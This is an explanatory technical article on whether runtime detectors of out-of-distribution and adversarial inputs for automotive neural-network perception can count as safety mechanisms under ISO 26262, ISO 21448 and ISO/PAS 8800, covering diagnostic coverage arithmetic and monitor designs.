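# Detectors of adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs as functional safety mechanisms

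## What is a safety mechanism, and why would an input detector be one?

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers in this field assume that parts will fail, so they build in components, called safety mechanisms, that detect failures and bring the machine to a safe state before anyone gets hurt. A safety mechanism's diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that it detects. Manufacturers include this figure in the calculations they use to show that a braking or steering system is safe enough.

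Many cars, aircraft and robots now perceive their surroundings through neural networks, programs that learn from labelled examples instead of following rules written by engineers. A network can miss a pedestrian even when every chip works perfectly. Researchers have responded by adding a second component, the input detector (also called a supervisor, runtime monitor or anomaly monitor), which checks each sensor input while the machine runs and raises an alarm when the network should not be trusted on it. A detector resembles a safety mechanism, but whether it can receive the same numerical credit depends on what the number measures.

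### Faults, errors and failures

Car makers take their safety vocabulary from ISO 26262, a series of standards for road vehicles. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2018) adapted it from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. The 2018 edition is still the published standard, though ISO marked it for revision in July 2024 and has a working draft of the next edition.

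In this vocabulary, a fault is an abnormal condition that can make a component fail. An error is a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the true one, and a failure is the end of the intended behaviour. Suppose a car stores its speed, 52 km/h, as the eight binary digits 00110100. A stray particle strikes the memory chip and flips the leftmost digit, so the stored speed becomes 180 km/h. The flipped digit is the fault, and the difference between the stored and true speeds is the error. If the brake controller uses the stored speed and brakes wrongly, that is the failure.

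A parity check interrupts this sequence. When the chip writes the speed, it adds a ninth digit that makes the total number of ones even. The number 52 has three ones, so the ninth digit is a one and the total is four. After the particle strike the total is five, and the circuit that reads the memory reports a fault. If two digits flipped, the total would be even again and the circuit would report nothing. Error-correcting codes add more digits and can locate a flipped digit as well as detect it. The hardware part of the standard (ISO, 2018) gives the example of a code that delivers the right value to the processor and also writes it back into memory, which removes the fault.

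Sensors need a different check, because nobody knows in advance what the right reading is. The usual solution is to fit two sensors and compare them. In *Degradation Detection in a Redundant Sensor Architecture*, Kajmakovic, Diwold and colleagues (2022) describe the standard arrangement, in which a comparator subtracts one reading from the other and the system stops or switches to a restricted mode when the difference passes a set limit. Many versions wait a short while first, so that a single odd reading does not stop the system. In one public dataset they examined, two sensors under the same chemical stress drifted apart over 730 days, and the difference crossed a limit of 25 millivolts on day 528. Stopping at that point is safe, but it lowers availability, the share of time for which the system does its job. The comparator also cannot detect when both sensors drift by the same amount,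 because the difference between their readings stays the same.

Under ISO's definition, a safety mechanism must react to a fault as well as detect it. It must keep the intended function going, bring the system into a safe state and hold it there, or alert a driver who can be expected to control the effect. A safe state is an operating mode without unreasonable risk after a failure, and for many systems it is "off". An alarm that nobody acts on therefore does not qualify. Detection and reaction together must also fit inside the fault tolerant time interval, which is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts.

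### Diagnostic coverage

The automation company's glossary entry, Schneider Electric's *diagnostic coverage*, gives the IEC 61508 definition as a ratio of two failure rates. Write λ_D for the rate of all dangerous failures of a component and λ_DD for the rate of those that the diagnostics detect. Then

DC = λ_DD / λ_D

and the rate that remains undetected is λ_DU = λ_D × (1 − DC). Engineers count these rates in "failures in time", or FIT. As *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains, one FIT is one fault in a billion hours.

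Suppose a memory chip has 1,000 FIT of dangerous failures, or one per million hours. If a check detects 900 FIT of them, its diagnostic coverage is 90 per cent and 100 FIT remain undetected. A check that detects 990 FIT has a coverage of 99 per cent and leaves 10 FIT undetected. Raising coverage by nine percentage points therefore reduces undetected failures by a factor of ten.

ISO sorts typical safety mechanisms into low, medium and high coverage, which correspond to 60, 90 and 99 per cent. IEC 61508 uses the same three levels. A developer can use these percentages as a starting point for a coverage claim but must still justify the claim.

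How much coverage a system needs depends on its automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL. Developers assign the level, from A (least strict) to D (most strict), by asking how badly a failure could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it could, and how well the people involved could still avert the harm. The targets that follow are these:

| Level | Single-point fault metric | Latent-fault metric | Limit on the rate of dangerous random hardware failures |
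|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | none | none |
| B | at least 90% | at least 60% | 100 FIT |
| C | at least 97% | at least 80% | 100 FIT |
| D | at least 99% | at least 90% | 10 FIT |

At level B the figures are recommendations. The chipmaker Infineon lists the same single-point targets on its support forum.

The single-point fault metric is closely related to diagnostic coverage. It is the share of the failure rate of all safety-related hardware that does not lead straight to a dangerous outcome, either because a mechanism catches the fault or because the fault is harmless. If the memory chip has another 1,000 FIT of harmless faults, and a check catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones, then 100 FIT out of 2,000 remain dangerous and the metric is 95 per cent, which is enough for level B but not for C. The limit in the last column applies to the whole system, so a single chip that leaves 10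 FIT undetected could use up the entire allowance at level D.

The latent-fault metric exists because safety mechanisms can fail too, and such a failure can go unnoticed until the mechanism is needed. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) includes these failures in a model of driver-assistance computers. It assumes 110 faults per million hours on a computing platform and ten per million hours in the safety mechanism itself. These rates are illustrative and, according to the paper, need not reflect reality. Under them, raising the mechanism's coverage from 60 to 99 per cent would reduce the platform's undetected faults from 44 to about one per million hours.

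All of this arithmetic concerns random hardware failures. ISO defines diagnostic coverage as a percentage of a hardware element's failure rate. That rate has to come from a recognised industry handbook, statistics on parts returned from the field, or structured expert judgement. If the evidence for a part's failure rate is too weak, the developer may add a safety mechanism instead, but the mechanism's coverage must then reach the system's target on its own. Engineers can check coverage figures because they have workable models of how hardware breaks. *HCCA-SAFE*, a 2026 paper on testing automotive chips, sorts faults into permanent ones, such as a circuit node stuck at one or zero, and transient ones, such as a bit flipped by radiation. Engineers can inject such faults and count how many the mechanism detects.

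Error coverage is the probability that a system recovers given that a fault has occurred. Even for hardware, this figure can make a safety mechanism look better than it is. *Towards an extensive set of criteria for safety and cyber-security evaluation* points out that error coverage lumps all kinds of failure together. The worst kind is silent failure, where the output is wrong but nothing indicates the error, so people go on trusting the output.

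### A missed pedestrian

People worry about neural networks because they can fail silently. The running example from here on is a car with a forward camera and an automatic emergency brake for pedestrians. The car travels at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres a second, and the system processes 10 frames a second, so the car covers about 1.4 metres between frames. A neural network, the perception model, draws a box around every person in the frame, and a controller brakes if a box lies in the car's path. A detector runs beside the model, scores each of the same frames, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

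Now a woman steps out between two parked cars, half hidden by an umbrella, and the model draws no box around her. The camera is working, the memory passes its parity check, and the processor has carried out every multiplication correctly. A brand-new computer of the same type would give the same empty output for the same frame. Because no hardware has failed, the miss does not count towards any hardware failure rate, and a parity check with 99 per cent coverage cannot catch it.

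This is called a functional insufficiency, a limit of a system's specification or performance that can cause harm although nothing has broken. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers it under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. The review *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles* describes the standard's subject as hazards from functional insufficiencies or misuse "in the absence of malfunctions". *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) works from the 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448 and uses nearly the same example as the one above, an object-recognition model that misclassifies what is in front of the car. SOTIF sorts situations by whether they are safe and whether the developer knows about them. The developer is expected to reduce the unsafe situations, which includes finding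 hazards that nobody had listed.

Some researchers would object that a fault does cause the miss. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) borrow their terms from dependability research, which defines faults more broadly. They trace the failures of learned models to physical faults, development faults and faults in the interaction with the surroundings, and they call runtime monitors fault-tolerance mechanisms. This usage is reasonable, because a gap in the training data resembles what ISO calls a systematic fault, which produces its failure deterministically and can be prevented only by changing the design or process. But calling the gap a fault does not bring coverage with it, because ISO's hardware metrics count only random faults.

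### Inputs that the model cannot handle

A detector checks for signs that an input is one of several kinds on which the model is unreliable. It cannot detect misses directly because it does not have the right answer either.

Developers begin by defining the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the system is meant to work, such as road types, speeds, weather and time of day. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, stress that safety claims hold only inside the ODD. If the developers of the emergency brake excluded snow, a snowstorm puts the car outside the ODD, and the safety claims about the brake no longer apply.

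An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike the data on which the model was trained. The image may look different, as when a model trained on daytime pictures has to work at night, or it may contain a kind of object that was absent from the training pictures. OOD inputs can occur well inside the operational design domain (ODD). Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with a model that reads traffic signs for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside its ODD, but a rare European sign is inside it, even though the model may never have learned that sign because it appears in only a few training images. The model may also fail to recognise signs with ample training images because of how its developers set up the training.

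That last case is an out-of-model-scope input, meaning one on which this particular model gives a wrong output, whether or not it resembles the training data. This is the category that matters for safety. Dario and colleagues, following earlier work by Guerin, treat unfamiliarity as at best a rough proxy for error, since a model may handle a strange image correctly and fail on an ordinary one. The image of the woman with the umbrella may be ordinary, in which case a detector that measures only strangeness would not flag it. The same detector might flag a man in a carnival costume whom the model had found without trouble. That would be a false alarm, meaning an alarm on an input that the model would have handled correctly.

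An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered to make the model err, for instance by wearing a jacket patterned to make the box disappear. Even the idea of a failure rate is hard to apply here, because an attacker chooses the moment and the picture, possibly with the detector in mind, whereas particles strike memory chips at random.

### Why treat a detector as a safety mechanism?

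The case for counting an input detector as a safety mechanism is that it does what the sensor comparator does. It runs alongside the component it guards, flags a dangerous condition that would otherwise go unnoticed, and can trigger a reaction. Henriksson and colleagues argue that a developer who follows the SOTIF process should end up with a safety requirement for such a detector. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) proposes an architecture for automated vehicles with two monitors. One compares several different perception systems by vote, much as the comparator compares two sensors, and the other looks for objects that may not have been in the training data. The monitor in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) is even closer to the emergency brake, because it is trained on labelled examples to predict whether a perception model has missed a person.

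The detector also needs a safe state to switch to. For the emergency brake, this can be a state in which the system turns itself off and warns the driver, who then drives without that protection. A driverless car has nobody to warn, so it needs a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the vehicle to a stable stop when it cannot continue.

The remaining question is whether a developer may still count the detector's catches as diagnostic coverage. Suppose that in a test the perception model misses a pedestrian in 100 frames, and the detector raises an alarm on 90 of them. The same division as for the memory chip gives 90 per cent, which would put the detector in the medium band. But the chip's figure refers to physical faults with an estimated rate per hour, while the detector's refers to those 100 frames and might be quite different after a week of fog or with one person in a patterned jacket.

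## How do input detectors work?

The 90 per cent in that example depends on where the developers set the alarm threshold. The threshold affects all detectors in the same way. Detectors differ mainly in how they compute the score, which should be high when the perception model is likely to be wrong.

### From score to alarm

Suppose the developers of the emergency brake try a detector on ten frames, each with one pedestrian in it. The model finds the pedestrian in six frames, which score 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.70. It misses the pedestrian in the other four, which score 0.45, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90. Three possible thresholds give these results:

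| Alarm if the score is above | Model's misses caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| 0.55 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 |
| 0.42 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 6 |

Lowering the threshold catches more misses but causes more false alarms. No threshold catches all four misses without a false alarm, because one frame that the model handled correctly scored higher than two that it got wrong. Only a better scoring method could both catch more misses and cause fewer false alarms. A threshold of zero would catch every miss by raising an alarm on every frame, so a detector's coverage figure means little without its false-alarm rate.

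Developers often have too few recorded failures to choose a threshold this way. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) instead uses ordinary data to set the threshold so that the detector accepts a high share of normal inputs. A common choice is 95 per cent. At 10 frames a second, a detector that rejects the other 5 per cent raises an alarm every two seconds on average. This method fixes how often the detector interrupts normal driving, but developers still don't know what share of failures it will catch, because that depends on inputs they did not have.

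### Three kinds of monitor

Dario and colleagues sort detectors by what they examine. An ODD monitor compares the operating conditions, such as position or weather, with the specified ones. An OOD monitor checks the input itself for differences from the training data. An out-of-model-scope monitor checks what the model computes from the input, either inside the network or at its output, for signs that this particular model is failing. Only ODD and OOD monitors can reject a frame before the model has processed it.

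Researchers published many of the methods below as OOD detectors, but Dario and colleagues classify any method that reads the model's internal values or outputs as an out-of-model-scope monitor. They do so because an odd internal value can come from a strange input or from an error in how the model processes an ordinary one. They conclude that developers should judge such a monitor by whether its alarms coincide with the model's errors.

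### Checking the operating conditions

Most ODD monitors are lists of rules. Dario and colleagues built one for an aircraft that uses a model to locate the runway in camera images during landing. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and within 4 degrees to either side. Roll and yaw must stay within 10 degrees, and pitch between −8 and 0 degrees. Satellite navigation and inertial sensors can supply these values, and the monitor rejects the image if any value is outside its range.

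Engineers can read, verify and certify rules like these, which is their main advantage. But a rule can only cover what some sensor measures. The specification for the runway model also required clear daylight and no fog, but the monitor could not check either condition because the images came without weather data. A rule on speed or rainfall would work for the emergency brake, but no such rule would flag the woman with the umbrella, because she appears in permitted conditions.

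Developers can also write rules for the image itself. Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, did this for a model that inspects photographs of welds at a Renault plant. They varied the brightness and blur of test images, noted the ranges in which the model still performed well, and set the monitor to raise an alarm outside those ranges. An independent laboratory then tested the monitor on 11,000 images. Depending on the type of degradation, it caught 90 to 100 per cent of the images with medium or heavy degradation, but 21 to 32 per cent of its alarms were on images with little or none. The laboratory did not count the model's wrong verdicts on welds, so these figures do not show what share of model errors the monitor would catch.

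### Comparing the input with the training data

An OOD monitor can set similar limits without testing the model. Dario and colleagues, following earlier work by Torens, compute four properties of every training image: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. They fit a curve to the training values of each property and set limits at its extremes, such as the outermost 1 per cent. The monitor raises an alarm if any property of a new image falls outside its limits. If each check rejects 1 per cent of ordinary images and the properties vary independently, the four together reject 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4 per cent.

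These statistics respond to covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same. Besides darkness, Hodge and colleagues list causes such as blurred cameras, loosened sensor mountings and heavier rain than the designers expected. Image statistics can catch all of these if the change is large enough, but they are poor at detecting changes in content, according to Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues' survey, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024). A dog on the road may barely change the image's brightness or number of edges, even if the model was never trained to recognise dogs.

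An autoencoder can detect some changes in content. This is a neural network that compresses an image x into a short code and then rebuilds an image x̂ from the code. Developers train it on ordinary images only, so it learns to rebuild those well and should do worse on unfamiliar ones. A typical score is the average squared difference over the n pixels,

r(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

and the monitor raises an alarm when r(x) exceeds a limit set during training. Some versions look for outliers among the codes instead.

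Averaging the error over the whole image makes small objects hard to detect. Suppose a strange object covers 1 per cent of the frame and the autoencoder rebuilds it five times worse than the rest. The average error then rises by only 4 per cent, which ordinary variation between frames could easily hide. Ferreira and colleagues raise the more general problem that two networks trained on the same data need not learn the same features. The autoencoder may therefore rebuild a frame badly when the perception model handles it well, or rebuild it perfectly when the model fails.

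### Reading the model's internal values

A neural network processes an image in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers, called features, to the next. Images of the same kind tend to produce similar features in the later layers. Several out-of-model-scope monitors record the typical features and raise an alarm when an image's features differ from them.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure the difference with the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much each feature normally varies. They run the training images through the network and compute the average feature list μ_c for each class c. They also compute a covariance matrix Σ, which records how strongly the features vary and how they vary together. For a new image with features f(x), the score is the squared distance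 to the nearest class average:

D²(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Suppose there are only two features, which vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 10. An image that lies 5 units from the class average in the first feature has a squared distance of 25. If it lies 5 units away in the second feature instead, the squared distance is only 0.25, because deviations of that size are normal for that feature. Real networks have thousands of features, and the covariance matrix often has no inverse, in which case developers use an approximation called the pseudo-inverse, as *Igeood* (2022) notes.

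Lee and colleagues also alter each image slightly to bring it closer to the nearest class, which separates familiar from unfamiliar images more clearly, and combine the distances from several layers in a weighted sum. In one of their tests, these steps raised the share of unfamiliar images caught from 55 to 96 per cent, at a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images. The developer sets the weights using examples that include abnormal inputs, and so needs some idea in advance of what such inputs will look like.

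The same distance can also serve as an OOD monitor for raw sensor signals. Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control*, applied it to a network that estimates an electric motor's rotor position from currents and voltages. They compared it with a simplified version of the distance and with two methods that estimate how densely the training data surround a new input. The full distance did best on signals shifted in time, the simplified one on signals with the wrong gain, and a histogram method on signals with a constant offset. None of the four methods met the requirements for any of these disturbances.

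Box abstraction replaces the distance with simple ranges. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, construct the monitor as follows:

1. Run the training images through the network and record the values in a chosen layer, keeping only the images that the network classified correctly.
2. Within each class, group similar lists of values into clusters.
3. For each cluster, store the lowest and highest value of every neuron. These ranges form a box.

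When a new image arrives, the network assigns it a class, and the monitor raises an alarm if the layer's values fall outside all of that class's boxes. In a small example from the paper, one class has a single box in which the first neuron ranges from 0 to 0.04 and the second from 0.27 to 0.39. An image with the values 0.02 and 0.30 would pass, while one with 0.02 and 0.45 would cause an alarm. The developer can reduce false alarms by enlarging the boxes instead of moving a threshold, but this also lets more unfamiliar images through.

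The check is fast because it needs only two comparisons per neuron and box, and by construction it never rejects an image that the developers used to build the boxes. But a box also contains combinations of values that never occurred in training. Clustering reduces this empty space but doesn't eliminate it. More generally, feature-based monitors can catch unfamiliar objects, image corruption and some errors on ordinary images if the failure produces unusual values in the monitored layers. If an unfamiliar animal produces the same features as a dustbin, neither the distance check nor the box check will flag it.

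### Reading the model's confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one number for each class, called a logit, and the class with the highest logit wins. The softmax function turns the logits f₁, f₂, … into positive numbers that add up to one:

p_c = exp(f_c) / Σᵢ exp(fᵢ)

The simplest confidence monitor raises an alarm when the largest p_c is too low. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed this score for finding both wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs. It also warned that the score is misleading as a probability of being right, because networks often assign high values to wrong answers.

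Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the p_c unchanged. For example, logits of 10, 2 and 1 give the winning class a value of 0.9995, and so do logits of 5, −3 and −4, even though the network responded much more strongly in the first case.

The energy score of Liu and colleagues keeps this information:

E(x) = −T log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ/T)

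T is a constant, usually 1, and a higher energy indicates a less familiar input. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that with T = 1, the energy is minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator, so every logit contributes to it. The two sets of logits above have energies of about −10 and −5. Liu and colleagues report a real case in which a network trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave its top class a probability of 1.0 for a familiar photograph and 0.99 for a picture of a house number. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11, far enough apart for a threshold to separate them.

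Liu and colleagues justify the energy score by arguing that training lowers the energy of the training images, so unfamiliar images should have higher energy. But ordinary training does nothing to raise the energy of images the network never processes, and some of them may also end up with low energy. Liu and colleagues therefore also propose training the network further to give high energy to a collection of outlier images. This works best if the outliers resemble the unfamiliar images the machine will receive in use.

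Confidence scores take almost no computation. Ferreira and colleagues found them promising for detecting new kinds of object, image corruption and adversarial inputs, but weaker at finding the model's actual errors. Other monitors try to measure uncertainty more directly. They run several networks on the same frame, or one network several times with different neurons switched off at random, and use the disagreement between the outputs as the score. If all the runs make the same mistake, the disagreement is low and the monitor doesn't flag the input. Multiple runs may also be too slow for use in a car.

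### From labels to boxes

Most of these methods come from image classification, where the model assigns one label to the whole image. A pedestrian detector instead performs object detection, which means it can draw any number of boxes, each with a position, a label and a confidence value. It can miss an object, detect one that isn't there, or draw a box in the wrong place.

Errors are harder to define for a model that predicts boxes around objects. Developers usually divide the area shared by the predicted and true boxes by the total area the two cover, and count the prediction as correct if this ratio, the intersection over union, exceeds a set value. For the runway model, Dario and colleagues chose 0.7, which is stricter than the more common 0.5, and counted the whole image as an error if the model missed a runway or detected one that wasn't there.

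Designers must also choose which values a monitor checks. For their runway detector, Dario and colleagues applied box abstraction to the logits behind each predicted bounding box. This can expose a false detection, but a monitor that works on individual detections has no values to check for an object the model misses. In the frame with the umbrella, for example, the model draws no box around the woman. The monitor could also check candidates that the model discarded for low confidence, but if the model barely responded to her, there may be no such candidate either. A score for the whole frame avoids this problem, but it combines information about one small pedestrian with information about everything else in view.

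### Consistency over time and between sensors

Some monitors infer a miss from other evidence. Ferreira and colleagues describe one method that looks for flicker, since a real object does not vanish and reappear from one video frame to the next. If the model draws a box around the woman in frames 1 and 3 but not in frame 2, the monitor can mark frame 2 as a probable miss. It can do so only after frame 3 arrives, a tenth of a second later, when the car has moved another 1.4 metres. It could react sooner by raising an alarm whenever a box disappears in the middle of the picture, but a person stepping behind a van would also trigger it. Related monitors learn which box sizes are normal at each position in the frame, or check whether an object's label keeps changing.

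Kaakai and Raffi propose a monitor that combines three time windows. It checks the current output, searches the recent past for oscillations, and extends the current trend to predict when the output will leave its permitted range. When they published, they had tested only the check on the current output. None of these checks helps if the model never detects the woman, because a series of empty outputs is consistent over time.

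Comparing sensors can catch even a persistent miss. The survey describes a monitor that runs object detection on images from two cameras and treats a disagreement as a possible missed object. Another monitor compares the camera model's map of the scene with measurements from lidar, a sensor that finds distances by timing reflected laser pulses. For the emergency brake, such a monitor could raise an alarm when a cluster of lidar points in the car's path has no matching camera box. These checks only work for tasks that involve geometry, since lidar distances cannot show whether a speed sign reads 30 or 80. They also fail when both sensors, or the models that process their data, miss the same person.

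### Traces of an attack

Ferreira and colleagues recommend dedicated monitors for adversarial inputs because an attack that fools the model is likely to fool general monitors too. Dario and colleagues class these inputs as errors on in-distribution data, since an attacker can change an ordinary picture too little for a person to notice. Such a change would not normally show up in image statistics, so detectors look for its effects on the model's behaviour.

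One trace of an attack is that the image's features may lie far from typical examples of the wrong class it has been pushed into. Lee and colleagues also use their Mahalanobis score to detect this, and choose the layer weights with the help of attacked images. They report that a detector tuned on one simple attack also recognised three more complex ones. Earlier methods measured how densely training examples surround the image in feature space, or how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from it.

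Fragility is another trace. A small adversarial change often depends on exact pixel values, so a slight further change can undo it. The monitor runs the model on the frame x and on an altered copy g(x), for instance after image compression, and uses the difference between the two outputs as its score:

s(x) = d(f(x), f(g(x)))

Here f(x) is the model's output and d is a measure of difference. Some versions randomly alter the model's weights instead of the picture. Either way, the model must run at least twice per frame. The patterned jacket would probably be harder to detect with this method, because a pattern that works from several distances and angles must already withstand larger changes than compression.

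A third method, which the survey also covers, traces the network's decision back to the input to map the pixels it depended on. The monitor compares this map with those of training images in the same class. This can reveal an attack if the decision depended on the wrong part of the image.

An attacker can also target the sensor itself, which leaves physical traces. Laser pulses fired at a lidar can make it record points where there is nothing. A solid object blocks the lidar's beams, so an apparent car is suspect if the lidar also measures the road directly behind it. Radar measures distance from the delay of an echo and speed from its change in frequency, and a real object's distance must change at the measured speed. If the frequency indicates an approach at 5 metres a second, the distance should shrink by half a metre between frames a tenth of a second apart, and a forged echo may fail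 this test. Someone can also try to fool a camera by projecting a picture of a person onto the road, but the lidar will measure only flat ground there.

These checks fail if the attacker forges every signal consistently, which takes more equipment and better timing than spoofing one sensor. They can also help against the patterned jacket, since the pattern may hide its wearer from the camera model while the lidar still measures a body in the car's path.

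## What do the standards let a developer claim?

A developer who fits one of these detectors to the emergency brake must convince an assessor that it makes the car safer, and the assessor will judge that claim against published standards. The most useful claim would be a coverage figure that enters the hardware calculation, as the parity check's figure does. Otherwise, the developer can use the detector as evidence in a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. None of the main standards sets a coverage figure for catching missed pedestrians, but they allow other claims, and developers can also claim ordinary hardware coverage for some detectors.

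### Faults that have a failure rate

The coverage bands of ISO 26262 apply only to random hardware faults. For systematic failures, such as a programming mistake, the developer follows a prescribed development process instead of calculating a failure rate. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither approach addresses the performance limits of learned components.

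A developer can still claim ordinary coverage of some faults for an input detector, because broken hardware often produces strange images. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through an example for the British Standards Institution (BSI) in which a car reads traffic signs. A check in front of the model rejects images that are too dark, are too noisy, or show camera damage such as dead pixels. Dead pixels, unlike darkness in the surroundings, are hardware faults, which have failure rates.

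Hawkins leaves random hardware faults to ISO 26262 and claims no coverage for the check. A developer who wanted to claim some could calculate it as for any other mechanism. If the camera has 200 FIT of dangerous faults, and fault-injection tests indicate that the check catches 180 FIT of them in time for a safe reaction, its diagnostic coverage for the camera is 90 per cent. If the check also flags 90 per cent of the foggy frames in which the model misses a pedestrian, those detections would not count towards that coverage, because the camera is working and fog has no FIT rate.

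ISO 26262 also applies to the detector's own electronics and software. If the detector's processor freezes, it can't raise an alarm, and the failure may go unnoticed until the perception model misses someone. The latent-fault metric covers such hidden failures. If the detector and the perception model share a processor, a single fault could disable both.

In some cases ISO 26262 requires no coverage. Abbaspour and colleagues analyse a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. Software must check whether the car is inside its ODD, and in their scenario it misidentifies a similar road nearby as the motorway. The feature offers to take over, the driver accepts, and the car may leave its lane and hit something.

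They rate the possible injuries as severe but probably survivable, the situation as improbable, and the event as normally controllable by the driver. This combination is classed as quality management (QM), which is below ASIL A and carries no safety integrity level. If the situation were one step more probable, the result would be ASIL A, which still has no target for the single-point fault metric. The ODD check could therefore be quite poor without breaching any hardware target.

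### Counting the remaining risk

ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, is stricter about the same scenario. As Abbaspour and colleagues apply it, the developer must assess the remaining risk whenever a hazard can injure someone and drivers cannot generally control it, however rarely the situation occurs. The hands-off feature meets both conditions, so a component with no integrity level under ISO 26262 still needs a safety analysis under ISO 21448.

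The developer then chooses a criterion for acceptable risk, such as that the new system must be at least as safe as the one it replaces, or that its benefits must outweigh any new risks. The developer uses this criterion to derive measurable validation targets for simulation, test tracks and public roads. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of no more than one undesired event per million kilometres.

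A detector can help to meet such a target. Let R₀ be the rate of hazardous misses without a detector and d the share of them that the detector and its reaction prevent. The remaining rate is

R = R₀ × (1 − d)

Suppose the emergency brake would have one hazardous miss every 100,000 kilometres. If the detector prevents nine out of ten of these misses, the rate falls to one per million kilometres, which meets the target. The formula has the same form as the one for undetected hardware failures, with d in place of diagnostic coverage.

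Under ISO 21448, by contrast, the developer claims a value of R for a stated ODD and needs evidence for it. The standard has no table of starting values for d and no band that a good detector could reach. If more pedestrians cross in the dark than the developer assumed, R₀ rises and the claim can fail even though the detector works as well as before. Road tests alone are an expensive way to support the claim. Even with no hazardous events, it takes about three million kilometres to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below one per million kilometres, assuming that events occur independently and at a constant rate.

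A false alarm that makes the car brake adds a risk of rear-end collision. Under a criterion that balances benefits against new risks, the developer must subtract this risk from the detector's benefit. Diagnostic coverage leaves out false alarms because it counts only the failures that a mechanism catches.

### AI as a safety mechanism

ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800, is the document that comes closest to naming learned detectors. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", requires less international agreement than a full ISO standard. ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components. According to its introduction, its scope includes both AI that performs a vehicle function and "the use of AI as a safety mechanism". The August 2024 draft already contained the quoted phrase.

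A car maker may therefore assign safety requirements to a neural network that checks another neural network. But the phrase does not specify a coverage figure. In the same introduction, ISO explains that AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk. The developer must instead write an assurance argument for the project, which is a structured case connecting each safety claim to evidence.

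According to Hawkins, developers must take sufficient measures to reduce the risk from errors of the AI components and argue that these measures are effective. They must also tell the designers of the surrounding system if the AI meets its requirements in only part of its input space.

A detector can help with this last duty by recognising when the car enters the part where the AI falls short. In Hawkins's example, the sign-reading model must reach 0.90 on mean average precision, a measure that combines missed signs, false detections and badly placed boxes. In tests, the chosen model reached this score when artificial haze was at or below 0.5 on the testers' scale. A check that rejected hazier images would prevent the model from being used where it is known to be weak.

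Hawkins sets numerical requirements for the model, for instance that it must correctly detect stop signs in 95 per cent of frames within 80 metres, but he sets no figure for the share of bad images that the rejection check must catch. He says only that a rejection could trigger a safe state in the wider system. A developer could therefore follow the example closely without measuring how many bad images the check catches.

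The specification covers protective measures in Clause 14.6 and Annex G. Clause 14.6 covers measures that keep the AI safe during operation, and a detector that runs in the car fits most naturally under its subclause 14.6.2, "Technical safety measures". Annex G covers architectural and development measures. In the August 2024 draft, its subclauses include architectural redundancy (G.1.2), out-of-distribution data and its mitigation (G.3.2) and dynamic environment monitoring (G.5.1), which correspond roughly to sensor comparison, OOD monitors and ODD monitors. The published edition keeps the numbers 14.6.2 and Annex G, but its contents list does not divide the annex into subclauses.

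ISO labels Annex G "informative", which means that it offers explanations and examples but imposes no requirements. A developer can cite it to show that a type of measure is recognised practice, but not that a particular OOD detector works on a particular camera. The annex gives much weaker support than the hardware part of ISO 26262, which gives a typical coverage value for each mechanism it lists.

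Abbaspour and colleagues show how a developer might fill the gap with project-specific numbers. For the hands-off feature, they start from the requirement that the car must use diverse sensing to confirm that it is inside its ODD. They derive these requirements, among others:

- The ODD check must compute a confidence score at least five times a second. If the score falls below 0.80, it must request a safe state within 100 milliseconds, which means alerting the driver and slowing down.
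- It must classify the road correctly at least 99 per cent of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours of continuous operation.
- Its accuracy may differ by no more than 2 per cent between urban, suburban and rural areas, and between dry and wet roads.

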